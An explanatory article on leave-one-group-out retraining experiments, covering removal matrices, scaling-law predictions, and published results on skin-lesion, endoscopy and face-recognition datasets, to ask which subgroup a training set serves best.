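# Leave-one-group-out experiments: finding which subgroup a training dataset serves best

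## What is removed, what is measured, and what "served best" can mean

A leave-one-group-out experiment measures how much each part of a training dataset matters to a machine-learning model. The model learns from examples such as photographs with the faces marked, sentences with their translations, or scans with a diagnosis. A subgroup, or group, is a set of examples that share a label, which may be a trait such as sex, ethnicity or language, or a source such as a hospital or a study. Models often work better for some groups than for others, and the training data is one possible reason. To test this, an experimenter deletes one group's examples, retrains the model on the rest, and compares the new model with the old one on every group, including the one removed from training. The experimenter then puts the group back and repeats the process with the next.

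The method goes by several names. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) call it an ablation study, or "Leave One Ethnicity Out", in *WIDER-FAIR*, a dataset of photographs labelled with the perceived ethnicity and sex of each face. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) call it leave-one-group-out retraining in *GUDA*, which is about image generators. They ask which artistic style in the training data contributed to a given picture, and they treat retraining as the standard for judging estimates that need less computation.

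### The procedure

The experimenter first needs group labels to know which examples to delete. Murata and colleagues assume that every example belongs to exactly one group, and they leave overlapping groups to future work. Real data can violate that assumption, since one photograph can show people of several ethnicities. Moussi and colleagues keep all the faces from an image together, so that they aren't split between the training and test sets.

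Next the experimenter sets aside a test set, which no model trains on. It has to contain every group and stay the same for all the models being compared; otherwise a difference in scores could come from the test instead of the training data. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) describes a test set that is balanced across groups and stays fixed while the training mix varies. Moussi and colleagues also matched the difficulty of the test images across groups. If one group's photographs were blurrier, its score would suffer for a reason unrelated to ethnicity.

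The experimenter then trains a baseline model on the full dataset and scores it on each group separately. Next, for each group, the experimenter removes that group's data, trains a new model with the same settings, and scores it on every group. For N groups, this makes N + 1 models. Most experiments need more, because training involves random choices. A number called the seed fixes those choices, and two seeds give two different models from the same data. Moussi and colleagues trained each model three times and averaged the scores. With four groups and three seeds, this takes fifteen training runs.

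Retraining large models from scratch costs too much, so Murata and colleagues start their larger models from a fixed pretrained state and repeat only the later training. The group is therefore deleted only from the later data, and the model still retains whatever it learned about the group from the pretraining data.

### The removal matrix

The result is a table of differences. Write S(all, h) for the baseline's score on group h, and S(all without g, h) for the score on h of the model trained without group g. The contribution of g to h is

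$$C(g, h) = S(\text{all}, h) - S(\text{all without } g, h).$$

It is positive if g's data helped h. Suppose a dataset has three groups, A, B and C, and the models reach the following invented scores, in percent correct.

| Training data (invented example) | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups (baseline) | 92 | 88 | 80 |
| Without A | 84 | 85 | 74 |
| Without B | 91 | 86 | 77 |
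| Without C | 93 | 87 | 68 |

Subtracting each lower row from the baseline row gives the removal matrix. Each row corresponds to the group removed, and each column to the group tested.

| Group removed (invented example) | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 12 |

Each diagonal entry is a group's own contribution, the effect of its data on that same group. Each off-diagonal entry is a cross-group contribution. For instance, removing A lowers C's score by 6 points, although all of C's own examples are still in the training set.

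The −1 in the bottom row means that A does slightly better when C's data is absent. This happens with real datasets too. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) removed one study at a time from a collection of skin-lesion images pooled from several studies. The largest study, SONIC, held 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Removing it raised the model's AUROC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. Sign conventions differ between papers. Rolf and colleagues also put the withheld study in the rows of their matrix, but they print the percent change after removal, so a helpful group has a negative number.

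A year later, *Striving for data-model efficiency* (Rolf, Packer and colleagues, 2022) named the phenomenon a negative data externality, which exists when adding randomly sampled training data raises the expected error of some group. This definition covers any increase in the amount of data, while a removal matrix compares only training with all of a group's data and training with none of it. A matrix can therefore have no negative entries even when the first half of a group's data helps another group and the second half hurts it.

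### The difference from cross-validation

The Python library scikit-learn has a function, *LeaveOneGroupOut*, with almost the same name but a different purpose. It splits the data so that a model trains on every group but one and is tested only on the group left out. According to the library's user guide, *Cross-validation*, the aim is to learn whether a model generalises to groups absent from its training data, such as new patients. In the invented example, the reduced models score 84, 86 and 68 on their missing groups, an average of 79.3. Without a baseline to subtract from, these scores don't show that A has lost 8 points and B only 2. The procedure also doesn't measure cross-group contributions.

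Some papers mix the terms. *Designing Data* (2023), a paper on motion-sensor data that treats people with small hands as one of its groups, calls its experiment "leave-one-out cross-validation". By the definitions above, it is a removal experiment, because it compares each reduced model with a model trained on all groups, using the same test data.

### Three designs

Deleting a group changes both the mix and the size of the training data. In plain removal, the experimenter accepts both changes and trains on what is left. Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, did this with a face dataset of four ethnic groups. Each deletion cut the training set from 1.2 million images to about 900,000, and removing African faces lowered accuracy on pairs of African faces from 92.92 to 80.25 percent. Plain removal is the right design for practical questions, such as what happens if a hospital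 withdraws its records. But it can't separate the effect of losing a particular group's examples from the effect of having less data, which in the face study was a quarter less.

A random-deletion control separates them. The experimenter trains one more model after deleting the same number of examples at random from the whole dataset, so that the size shrinks and the mix stays roughly as it was. The contribution under plain removal then splits into two parts:

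$$S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{without } g} = (S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{random}}) + (S_{\text{random}} - S_{\text{without } g}).$$

The first bracket is the cost of having fewer examples. The second is the effect of the changed mix at equal size.

The split can completely change the interpretation of a result. *ReuScope* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies 37,607 training images from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. One of the four sources, Kvasir-Capsule, supplies 72 percent of the images, and removing it leaves 10,596. The scores below are balanced accuracies in percent, averaged over ten seeds. Balanced accuracy is the share of images the model classifies correctly for each type of finding, averaged over the ten types.

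| Test images | Trained on all | Random deletion | Without Kvasir-Capsule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sources | 82.5 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| The three other sources | 74.5 | 69.5 | 75.7 |

On the full test set, where Kvasir-Capsule images are again 72 percent, removing them from training lowers the score by 21.4 points. The smaller training set accounts for 4.6 of those points and the changed mix for 16.8. In the second row, the score on the other sources rises by only 1.2 points because two larger effects nearly cancel. The smaller training set lowers the score by 5.0 points, and the changed mix raises it by 6.2. Plain removal shows only the net change, so on its own it would understate how much the Kvasir-Capsule images matter to the other sources.

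In size-matched removal, every model, including the baseline, trains on the same number of examples. Moussi and colleagues chose this design, as did *Designing Data*. It makes the same comparison as the second bracket above, but without the full-data model. Suppose there are four groups of 1,000 examples each and a limit of 3,000 per model. The baseline trains on 750 examples from each group, and a model without group g trains on 1,000 from each of the other three. Removing g therefore replaces its 750 examples with 250 more from each remaining group, including the group being evaluated. A cross-group contribution then measures the value of g's examples relative to their replacements. A negative entry is weak evidence that g's data does any harm, because the replacements may only have been more useful.

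Equalizing size doesn't control for everything either. Choi and colleagues trained all their models for ten passes through the data. One pass took 293 batches with the full set and 82 with the reduced sets, so the baseline also received more than three times as many parameter updates. Removing a source can also shift the balance of labels. To check for this, they drew a training set from the full data with as many images of each type of finding as the set without Kvasir-Capsule, using Kvasir-Capsule images first wherever there were any. But the dominant source now differed from one type of finding to another, so a model could guess the finding from the look of the source, and the score on the three other sources dropped sharply to 38.8 percent.

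### Three readings of "served best"

If "served best" means having the highest baseline score, the invented dataset serves group A best, with a score of 92. This is probably the meaning that matters to people who use the finished model, and it requires only the top row of the score table, with no groups removed. But a high score can come from easy test examples as well as from good training data.

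B's score falls by only 2 points when its own data is removed, compared with 8 for A and 12 for C when theirs is. If the best-served group is the one whose score depends least on its own data, that group is B. The small drop could mean that the other groups' examples teach the model nearly everything it needs for B, or that B's own examples were too few or too poor to help much. B's score of 86 without its own data suggests the first explanation. If B had scored 55 with its data and 53 without, the drop would still be 2 points, but nobody would call B well served. Which group loses most depends on the unit. C loses the most points, but A's error rate doubles, from 8 to 16 percent, while C's grows by a factor of 1.6, from 20 to 32 percent. B loses least on both measures.

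C gains most from other groups' data. The cross-group contributions in its column add up to 9 points, against 4 for B and 0 for A. Yet C has the lowest baseline score and the largest own contribution, so the other two readings put it last. (The rows answer the reverse question, whose data helps the others: A's gives them 9 points in total, C's gives them nothing.)

The sum of 9 is only a rough figure. Murata and colleagues point out that the effects of groups are generally not additive, and if the model learns the same thing from A and B, removing either one alone changes little because the other is still there. Training a model on C's data alone and comparing it with the baseline avoids the problem. If that model scored 62, the gain from all the other data would be 18 points, twice the sum from the matrix. *To Pool or Not To Pool* (2024) makes this kind of comparison on an artificial dataset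 with one large group and two small ones. Models trained on the pooled data almost always had lower error on the small groups than models trained on each small group separately.

### Disparity and the error ratio

Many studies also report one number for how unequal a model's scores are. The usual choice is the disparity, the standard deviation of the scores across groups. With K groups, a score $S_g$ for each group g and their mean $\bar{S}$, it is

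$$\text{Disparity} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g}(S_g - \bar{S})^2}.$$

Moussi and colleagues compute it from recall, the share of the faces in the test images that the model finds. Face-recognition studies, among them Huber and colleagues and *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness* (2024), add the skewed error ratio, which divides the highest error rate of any group by the lowest. Perfect equality gives a disparity of 0 and a ratio of 1. For the invented scores the values are:

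| Training data (invented example) | Disparity (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All groups (baseline) | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Without A | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Without B | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Without C | 10.7 | 4.6 |

Removing C makes the model more unequal on both measures, as expected when the weakest group loses its data. Removing A lowers every group's score, including C's from 80 to 74, but the disparity stays at 5.0 and the error ratio improves. The ratio improves because the lowest group error rate nearly doubles, from 8 percent (A's) to 15 percent (B's), while the highest, C's, rises only from 20 to 26 percent. The ratio also doesn't reflect the overall level of error, so 1 percent against 0.5 gives the same value as 40 percent against 20. A fall in either measure is therefore an improvement only if the individual groups' scores have not dropped.

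## What theory predicts when a group's data is removed

A removal matrix shows the results of particular training runs. Predicting those results requires a formula that links each group's error to the amounts of data in the training set. Rolf and colleagues proposed such a formula in 2021, but their own experiment on skin-lesion images contradicts one of its predictions about removal.

### The scaling model

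A model's error usually falls quickly as the training set starts to grow, and then more and more slowly. Rolf and colleagues describe this with power laws, one set for each group. Let $n_g$ be the number of training examples from group g, and n the number from all groups together. The expected error on g is then approximately

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g.$$

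The first term is the part of the error that only g's own examples can reduce. An example from any group reduces the second term. The constant $\delta_g$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The exponents set how fast each term shrinks. Doubling g's own data halves the first term if p is 1, but reduces it by only 13 percent if p is 0.2.

A linear model shows where the two terms come from. Suppose salaries rise with experience and other features at the same rate in cities A and B, but each city adds its own fixed amount:

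$$y = \beta \cdot x + c_g + \text{noise}.$$

Here x holds d features, $\beta$ holds their weights, which both cities share, and $c_g$ is the separate intercept of city g. Every example helps to estimate $\beta$, but only examples from A help to estimate $c_A$. If the noise has variance v and n is much larger than d, the expected squared error of a least-squares fit on group A is about

$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{d}{n}\right).$$

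The 1 stands for noise that no model can predict, $1/n_A$ for the error in the intercept, and $d/n$ for the error in the shared weights. With 20 features, a noise variance of 1, and 1,000 examples from A and 9,000 from B, the avoidable error on A is 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003. Removing B's examples raises it to about 0.021, entirely because the error in the shared weights grows.

### Predictions for the removal matrix

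Under plain removal of group g, another group h keeps all its own examples while the total falls from n to $n - n_g$. Subtracting the two errors gives the predicted cross-group contribution:

$$C(g, h) = \tau_h^2\left[(n - n_g)^{-q} - n^{-q}\right].$$

g enters this expression only through its size, so groups of equal size should contribute equally to h, and all the off-diagonal entries in h's column should be the same. The face dataset of Huber and colleagues allows a direct test because its four ethnic groups are about equal in size. The expression also can't be negative, so removing a group should never help another.

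The groups' contributions also don't add up. With four groups of 1,000 examples and q = 0.3, removing two groups hurts performance on a third 2.6 times as much as removing one, because each lost example matters more when fewer remain. The two removed groups are mildly redundant, since either can partly replace the other.

Size-matched removal reverses the predicted sign. The total stays the same, but some of the replacement examples come from h, so h's error should fall. The law therefore predicts no positive entries off the diagonal of a size-matched matrix, even if every group's data is useful to every other group. A positive entry would mean that g's examples helped h more than a replacement set that included some of h's own.

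### Skin lesions in two age groups

Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets, letting the exponents differ between groups. One dataset came from the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin-lesion images, which they split into patients under 55 and patients of 55 or older. They varied the size and mix of the training set, trained 1,240 models, and measured the error as 1 − AUROC, which is 0 when the model ranks every malignant lesion above every benign one. The fitted values were:

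| Test group | σ | p | τ | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 or older | 0.61 | 0.20 | about 0 | 1.9 |
| Under 55 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

Take a training set with 4,092 images from each age group, 8,184 in all, and remove the older patients. For the younger patients the law predicts a loss of

$$0.61^2 \times (4092^{-0.3} - 8184^{-0.3}) = 0.372 \times (0.0825 - 0.0670) \approx 0.006$$

in AUROC. Removing the younger patients instead should cost the older ones nothing, because their fitted τ is close to zero.

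Older patients' skin may be informative about younger patients' skin but not the reverse. The labels could also explain the result. In this dataset, 31.4 percent of the older patients' images show malignant lesions, against 8.4 percent of the younger patients', so removing the older half would delete almost four fifths of the malignant examples. The law depends only on the number of examples, not their labels, so fitting it can't show which explanation is right.

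The fitted values are also unstable. The near-zero τ for older patients has an estimated standard deviation of 19,000. With q at 1.9, the second term is tiny for almost any τ. Even a τ of 100 would add only about 0.001 to the error at 4,092 images. Rolf and colleagues found that the estimates also changed with the choice of training subsets and with the minimum group size they allowed in the fit. They warn against treating the estimates as exact or prescriptive.

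Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, repeated the fitting procedure on chest X-rays. For one of the two sexes, they estimated a τ of 3,137, with a standard deviation of 13,746. They think the estimate is unstable because some groups don't improve when their share of the data grows, which leaves no curve to fit. In Rolf's datasets, every group improved at least somewhat.

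### The best mix under the law

The same law gives the mix of groups that minimises the average error over a population when the total n is fixed. If group g makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of the population and all groups have the same p, its best share of the training set is

$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_k (\gamma_k \sigma_k^2)^{1/(p+1)}}.$$

The second term of the law drops out because n doesn't change. If two groups have equal σ, p = 1, and one group makes up 10 percent of the population, that group's best share of the training data is √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9), or 25 percent. This share lowers the population average of the first term by a fifth compared with sampling in proportion to the population. An equal split gives the same average as proportional sampling.

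Finding the exact best mix of groups may matter little. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the accuracy of a simple classifier for 117,649 mixes of four groups. The balanced mix reached 92.1 percent on a balanced test set, and the best tenth of all mixes, including some that were far from balanced, scored above 91.8 percent.

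Estimating the best mix of groups from a small sample is risky. Rolf and colleagues drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 history and fantasy book reviews. They used each sample to estimate which mix of the two genres in a new training set of 40,000 reviews would minimise error on the worse-served genre. The recommended share of history reviews ranged from 0.002 to 82 percent.

The formula gives every group with a positive σ a positive share, so following it never means leaving such a group out.

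### When none of a group's own data is left

Calculating the diagonal of the removal matrix requires the error at $n_g = 0$, where the first term becomes infinite. For older patients, the fitted formula gives an error of 0.07 with 4,092 of their own images, 0.13 with 200 and 0.37 with a single image. With none, it gives infinity, although the error, 1 − AUROC, can't exceed 1. Rolf and colleagues only claim that the law holds above a minimum group size, which they set at 200 for this dataset. It therefore doesn't cover how removing all of a group's data affects that group's own error.

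In the linear example, if the data has no examples from city A, nothing in it determines $c_A$. If the model uses B's intercept instead, the expected squared error on A rises by about $(c_A - c_B)^2$. This increase is finite and depends on how different the groups are, but the scaling law has no term for that difference.

Alloula and colleagues derive a comparable result for neural networks. A pretrained network first turns an image into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and a final layer turns those numbers into a prediction. For images with the same label, let ε be the total variation distance between the representations of two groups. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the groups' images fall in any given region of the representation space. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the experimenter retrains only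 the final layer on two different mixes, then for each group

$$|\text{change in group accuracy}| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{change in overall accuracy}|.$$

The bound holds even if one of the mixes contains no examples of the group. It is only an upper limit, so when ε is large, the loss could be large but need not be.

In a test with handwritten digits, a network had to tell odd digits from even ones, and the images were red or green. Accuracy on red digits hardly depended on whether the retraining data included any red digits. When Alloula and colleagues grouped the images into low and high digits, accuracy on a group dropped sharply as its share of the retraining data approached zero. The distance ε was 0.17 for this grouping, about twice the value for colour. At that distance, the bound would allow a drop in a group's accuracy of 34 percentage points plus any change in overall accuracy.

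Removing a group's data affects real groups just as unevenly. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its retraining data included them. A skin-lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when its retraining data included none of them. The retraining sets being compared were the same size, and the networks had already been trained once on data that included both groups. When Alloula and colleagues trained some models from scratch, the effects were stronger.

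### Leaving out one study at a time

Rolf and colleagues left out one skin-lesion study at a time, which tests the assumption that more data never hurts. The studies all came from the ISIC archive, and each study's share of the training set matched its share of the 4,238 test images. For every condition, they retrained an image network that had been pretrained on other images, using ten seeds. They did the same for the ten smaller sub-studies that make up the archive.

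As expected, the score on a study generally fell when its own images were removed. The effects of removing one group on another didn't follow the law. Removing studies with few malignant lesions could raise the score on studies with many, while the scores on some sub-studies fell markedly when a different sub-study was removed. The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because Rolf and colleagues used plain accuracy for three of the groups and AUROC for the rest. Those three contain only benign or only malignant lesions, and AUROC needs both.

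The SONIC result violates the law most clearly. Removing this all-benign study cut the training set by 44 percent but raised AUROC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. Under the law, removing data can only lower AUROC or leave it unchanged. With the parameters for younger patients, the law would predict a loss of about 0.004, but this is only a rough guide because those parameters come from the archive without SONIC.

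### What the benign images may have done

Rolf and colleagues suggest that label proportions are part of the reason. About 18 percent of the images from the other studies show malignant lesions. Adding SONIC lowers the share to about 10 percent, so a model trained on all the data is fitted to a lower rate of malignancy than the other studies have.

But this can't be the whole explanation. If the model lowered its estimate of malignancy by the same amount for every image, it would miss more cancers at a fixed threshold, but the ranking would stay the same, and so would AUROC. In the worked example in *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, accuracy on another set of ISIC images differed significantly between groups, apparently because their malignancy rates differed, but AUROC did not differ significantly. SONIC changed AUROC, so it must have altered how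 the model ranks lesions.

One possible cause is the coloured patches that lie next to the lesions in the SONIC images. According to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), the patches come from a study of moles in children. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign ISIC images and in none of the malignant ones. A model can therefore label nearly half of the benign images correctly without using the lesion. Their classifier did use this shortcut. When they pasted patches into malignant images that it had classified correctly, it classified 69.5 percent of them as benign.

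If SONIC was harmful because of the shortcut, training on the same images without patches should produce a better model. Nauta and colleagues painted over the patches with artificial skin and retrained. The new classifier relied on patches much less, but its overall performance barely changed. This is evidence against the shortcut as the main cause, but it isn't decisive, because Nauta and colleagues retrained only the last layers of their network, while Rolf and colleagues fine-tuned theirs.

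The training schedule may also have contributed. Unlike Choi and colleagues in their work on endoscopy images, Rolf and colleagues kept the number of parameter updates roughly equal for all models. SONIC images took up 44 percent of the baseline's training, so with equal updates, the model trained without them saw each remaining image about 1.8 times as often as the baseline did.

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, give some reason to take this seriously. Their model, trained on the ISIC images with the patches included, reached an AUROC of 0.922 on images without patches. That is higher than both of Rolf's models, although the random split of the data was different. When they changed the training method to focus on whichever type of image had the highest loss, the figure was 0.923, practically the same. SONIC's harm may therefore depend on how one trains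 the model. (On all images together the first model scored 0.957, because the patch images are so easy. Testing on the full archive would have hidden the weaker performance on the rest.)

Whatever the cause, the law fails here. The same procedure produced a worse model for the other studies when it had more data.

### Why removing data can help

In their 2022 paper, Rolf and colleagues point out that earlier scaling laws usually assume more data never hurts, and they show how a small change to the linear example makes that assumption fail. The groups still have different intercepts, but the model can now use only one, so every example from B pulls that intercept away from the best value for A.

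The trade-off is easiest to see without the features, when the model estimates only the intercept. Pooling the groups makes the estimate less noisy but moves it toward B. For a noise variance v, B's data helps A only if

$$(c_A - c_B)^2 < v\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right).$$

With v = 1 and 100 examples from each group, B helps as long as the intercepts differ by less than 0.14. With 10,000 from each, the limit is 0.014. A difference between groups that is harmless in a small dataset can therefore be harmful in a large one, because A has enough data of its own and gains little from B's.

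Rolf and colleagues found this pattern in book reviews. Adding reviews from the other genre tended to lower a genre's AUROC only once the training set already had enough reviews from that genre, and the losses were small. In their experiments on toxic online comments, other groups' data sometimes hurt the performance of larger language models more than that of smaller ones, even though a model with more parameters could in principle learn to fit each group.

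One group's data can harm predictions for another even when both groups follow exactly the same rule. In their other example, B's measurements are much noisier than A's. A small or moderate amount of B's data makes predictions for A worse, and a very large amount makes them better again. Giving B's examples less weight in training is better than deleting them, which loses that later benefit. In the first example, the remedy is to give each group its own intercept. A negative entry in a removal matrix doesn't show which remedy is right, because it looks the same in both cases.

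Unequal group sizes can cause harm by themselves. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) studies linear classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on each side. In one dimension, this is halfway between the most extreme examples of the two classes. A larger class usually has more extreme examples. For normally distributed data, the furthest of 10,000 examples is typically about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, and the furthest of 100 about 2.5. This shifts the boundary about 0.7 standard deviations into the smaller class, and discarding examples from the larger class moves it back. If the data has a hard limit, as in a uniform distribution, the most extreme examples of both classes are close to that limit, so discarding examples does not help.

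A shifted boundary alone leaves AUROC unchanged, but when the imbalance is between groups within the classes, the boundary also tilts, which changes the ranking of examples. Something similar could have happened with SONIC, which greatly increased the number of benign images of one kind, though nobody has shown that this theory applies to the networks in that experiment.

Other scaling laws make room for such effects by letting the mix of sources matter as well as the total. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe one that Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed in 2021, in which the loss depends on both. *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport* (2023) goes further and lets the rate of improvement change with the mix:

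$$\text{loss} = -\alpha(\text{mix}) \log N + C(\text{mix}),$$

where N is the number of training examples. Removing a group changes N, α and C together, so its contribution to another group can be positive or negative. The price is that α and C are now unknown functions, and estimating them requires results from models trained on several different mixes.

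## Removing one ethnicity or one sex from a face dataset

Two teams have removed one ethnic group at a time from the face dataset BUPT-Balancedface and scored their models on the same test set. The dataset contains about 1.25 million photographs of 28,000 people, 7,000 from each of the groups it labels African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Huber and colleagues removed groups to create strongly biased models, whose behaviour they then tried to explain. Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, wanted to know how the mix of groups in training affects accuracy. Comparing the two experiments shows which parts of a removal matrix stay the same when a different team repeats the work.

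### How the models recognise a face

Both teams trained networks for verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The system accepts two photographs as the same person if the similarity between their embeddings exceeds a threshold.

During training, a final layer classifies each photograph by identity. The experimenter discards this layer before testing, because the test uses photographs of people who were not in the training set. To tell these people apart, the rest of the network must have learned which differences between two photographs indicate different people and which come only from the lighting, the pose or the years between the photographs.

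The test set, Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), has 6,000 pairs for each ethnic group. Half show one person twice and half show two people, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Both faces in a pair always belong to the same group, so a model can't succeed by noticing that two people differ in ethnicity. According to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), RFW uses the most difficult pairs of different people within each ethnicity, whereas another common test set draws them at random.

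(Kolla and Savadamuthu give the number of pairs as 12,000 per group. *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models* (2022) gives 6,000, as Huber and colleagues do, and every group score that Kolla and Savadamuthu print corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 6,000. The larger figure is probably a slip.)

### Two removal matrices from one dataset

Both teams used plain removal, so each reduced model trained on the remaining 21,000 people. Huber and colleagues trained a 34-layer network for 50 passes through the data. Kolla and Savadamuthu trained a 50-layer network for 35 passes, with a different loss function and different face-cropping software. Each team trained one model per condition.

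The scores of Huber and colleagues give the following contributions, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Group removed | To African faces | To Asian faces | To Caucasian faces | To Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 12.67 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Asian | 0.62 | 9.33 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Caucasian | 0.99 | 0.52 | 4.79 | 0.92 |
| Indian | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 3.85 |

The same calculation for Kolla and Savadamuthu gives:

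| Group removed | To African faces | To Asian faces | To Caucasian faces | To Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 11.80 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| Asian | 1.10 | 8.77 | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| Caucasian | 1.28 | 0.45 | 4.89 | 0.76 |
| Indian | 0.62 | −0.28 | 0.42 | 3.43 |

The own contributions on the diagonals are in the same order, from African (highest) to Indian (lowest), and corresponding values differ by at most 0.9 points.

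The smaller training set can't account for losses of this size. Removing one group also leaves the other three with about a quarter less training data in total, yet they lose only about 0.7 points on average. They would probably lose somewhat more if a quarter of the photographs were deleted at random, since that would also remove a quarter of their own examples, but neither team ran that control. Both teams also fixed the number of passes through the data, so their baselines received about a third more parameter updates than the reduced models, which may have inflated all the contributions a little.

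The agreement is good evidence that each group's own contribution doesn't depend much on the network or on chance in a particular training run. It is weaker evidence about other collections of faces, because both teams used the same photographs for training and testing.

The labels add some uncertainty too. *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition* (Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern, 2023) explains that BUPT's labels come from people's nationality and an automatic classifier, neither of which reliably indicates ethnicity. Some African faces may therefore remain in the training set after the African group is removed. If so, the matrix understates how much African faces depend on their own data.

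### One threshold for everyone

Kolla and Savadamuthu score each group at its own best similarity threshold, but a system in use may have only one threshold for everybody. The matrices therefore leave out any extra errors that a shared threshold would cause.

They also scored all the pairs together, with one threshold for all four groups. Removing African faces lowered this combined accuracy from 95.1 to 86.6 percent, a loss of 8.6 points, while the four separate scores fell by only 3.8 points on average. Removing Asian faces lowered the combined accuracy by 4.7 points and the separate scores by an average of 2.9.

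The likely reason is that a model trained without African faces rates two African strangers as more similar than two Caucasian strangers. A threshold strict enough to tell African strangers apart then rejects many pairs of photos that show the same Caucasian person, while a looser one accepts African strangers as the same person. A false match like this led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams in January 2020. Kolla and Savadamuthu describe that case and cite tests of hundreds of algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In those tests, false match rates varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100 and were highest for East African, West African and East Asian faces. Missed match rates varied by a factor of 3 at most.

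### What the groups contribute to each other

The cross-group contributions are small. Most lie between 0.4 and 1.3 points, and half a point is 30 of the 6,000 test pairs. With one training run per condition, many of the differences between these contributions could be due to chance.

They still allow a rough test of the scaling law's prediction that groups of equal size contribute equally to any other group, because the BUPT groups are nearly equal in size. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) lists about 325,000 images for each group except the Indian one, which has 275,095, so the contributions of Indian data should be about a sixth smaller.

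In the first matrix, the column for Indian faces fits the law reasonably well, with entries of 0.87, 0.70 and 0.92. The column for Asian faces doesn't fit, because African data contributes 0.97 points, nearly twice as much as Caucasian or Indian data. African data also contributes the most to Asian faces in the second matrix. The entry of −0.28 in the second matrix also contradicts the law, but it represents a difference of 17 pairs, and the same entry in the first matrix is +0.57.

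Adding up each row gives a rough ranking of the groups by how much they help the others:

| Group removed | Total to other groups, Huber and colleagues | Total to other groups, Kolla and Savadamuthu |
|---|---|---|
| African | 2.63 | 3.26 |
| Asian | 1.77 | 2.78 |
| Caucasian | 2.43 | 2.49 |
| Indian | 1.83 | 0.76 |

The only placing that recurs is African data's first place. In the first matrix, African data leads Caucasian data by 0.2 points, or 12 test pairs, which would be weak evidence on its own.

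Hong and colleagues provide some support for these results by adding groups instead of removing them. They started with people from one group and added people from another group, or more from the same one, in steps, with five trials. They measured AUROC, which here reflects how well a model ranks pairs of photos of the same person above pairs of different people. On BUPT, adding African or Caucasian faces improved the scores of all four groups more than adding Asian or Indian faces did. No addition lowered any group's score, which fits the removal matrices, where 23 of the 24 cross-group entries are positive.

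However, they found that Asian and Indian test faces gained more from extra African or Caucasian training faces than from extra faces of their own group. This conflicts with the diagonals of the removal matrices, where no other group's data comes close to replacing a group's own.

The photographs may explain part of the conflict. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* reports that Asian and Indian faces take up a different share of the picture in the training set than in the test set, so training on them could be poor preparation for the test. Both removal experiments crop each picture to the face, which should reduce this mismatch. But Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern after controlling for face size. The difficulty of the RFW pairs doesn't seem to be the cause either. *Rethinking Common Assumptions* also used 6,000 RFW pairs per group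 and, according to Hong and colleagues, found that African and Caucasian training data gave the best accuracy on every group. Hong and colleagues built on that study's code, so something in the shared training procedure may be responsible.

The choice of dataset matters as well. On VMER, another collection that Hong and colleagues tested, each group gained most from its own data.

### Which group BUPT serves best

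The next table has the figures for the three readings of "served best". The first number in each cell comes from Huber and colleagues and the second from Kolla and Savadamuthu.

| Group tested | Baseline score | Score without its own data | Total contribution from other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 92.92 / 94.85 | 80.25 / 83.05 | 2.48 / 3.00 |
| Asian | 93.30 / 94.37 | 83.97 / 85.60 | 2.06 / 1.24 |
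| Caucasian | 95.67 / 96.97 | 90.88 / 92.08 | 1.63 / 2.01 |
| Indian | 94.02 / 95.48 | 90.17 / 92.05 | 2.49 / 3.04 |

Caucasian faces have the highest baseline score in both experiments, although Caucasian people don't outnumber any other group in the dataset. RFW doesn't match the difficulty of its pairs across groups, so an easier test could explain part of the lead. Kolla and Savadamuthu think photo quality also plays a role.

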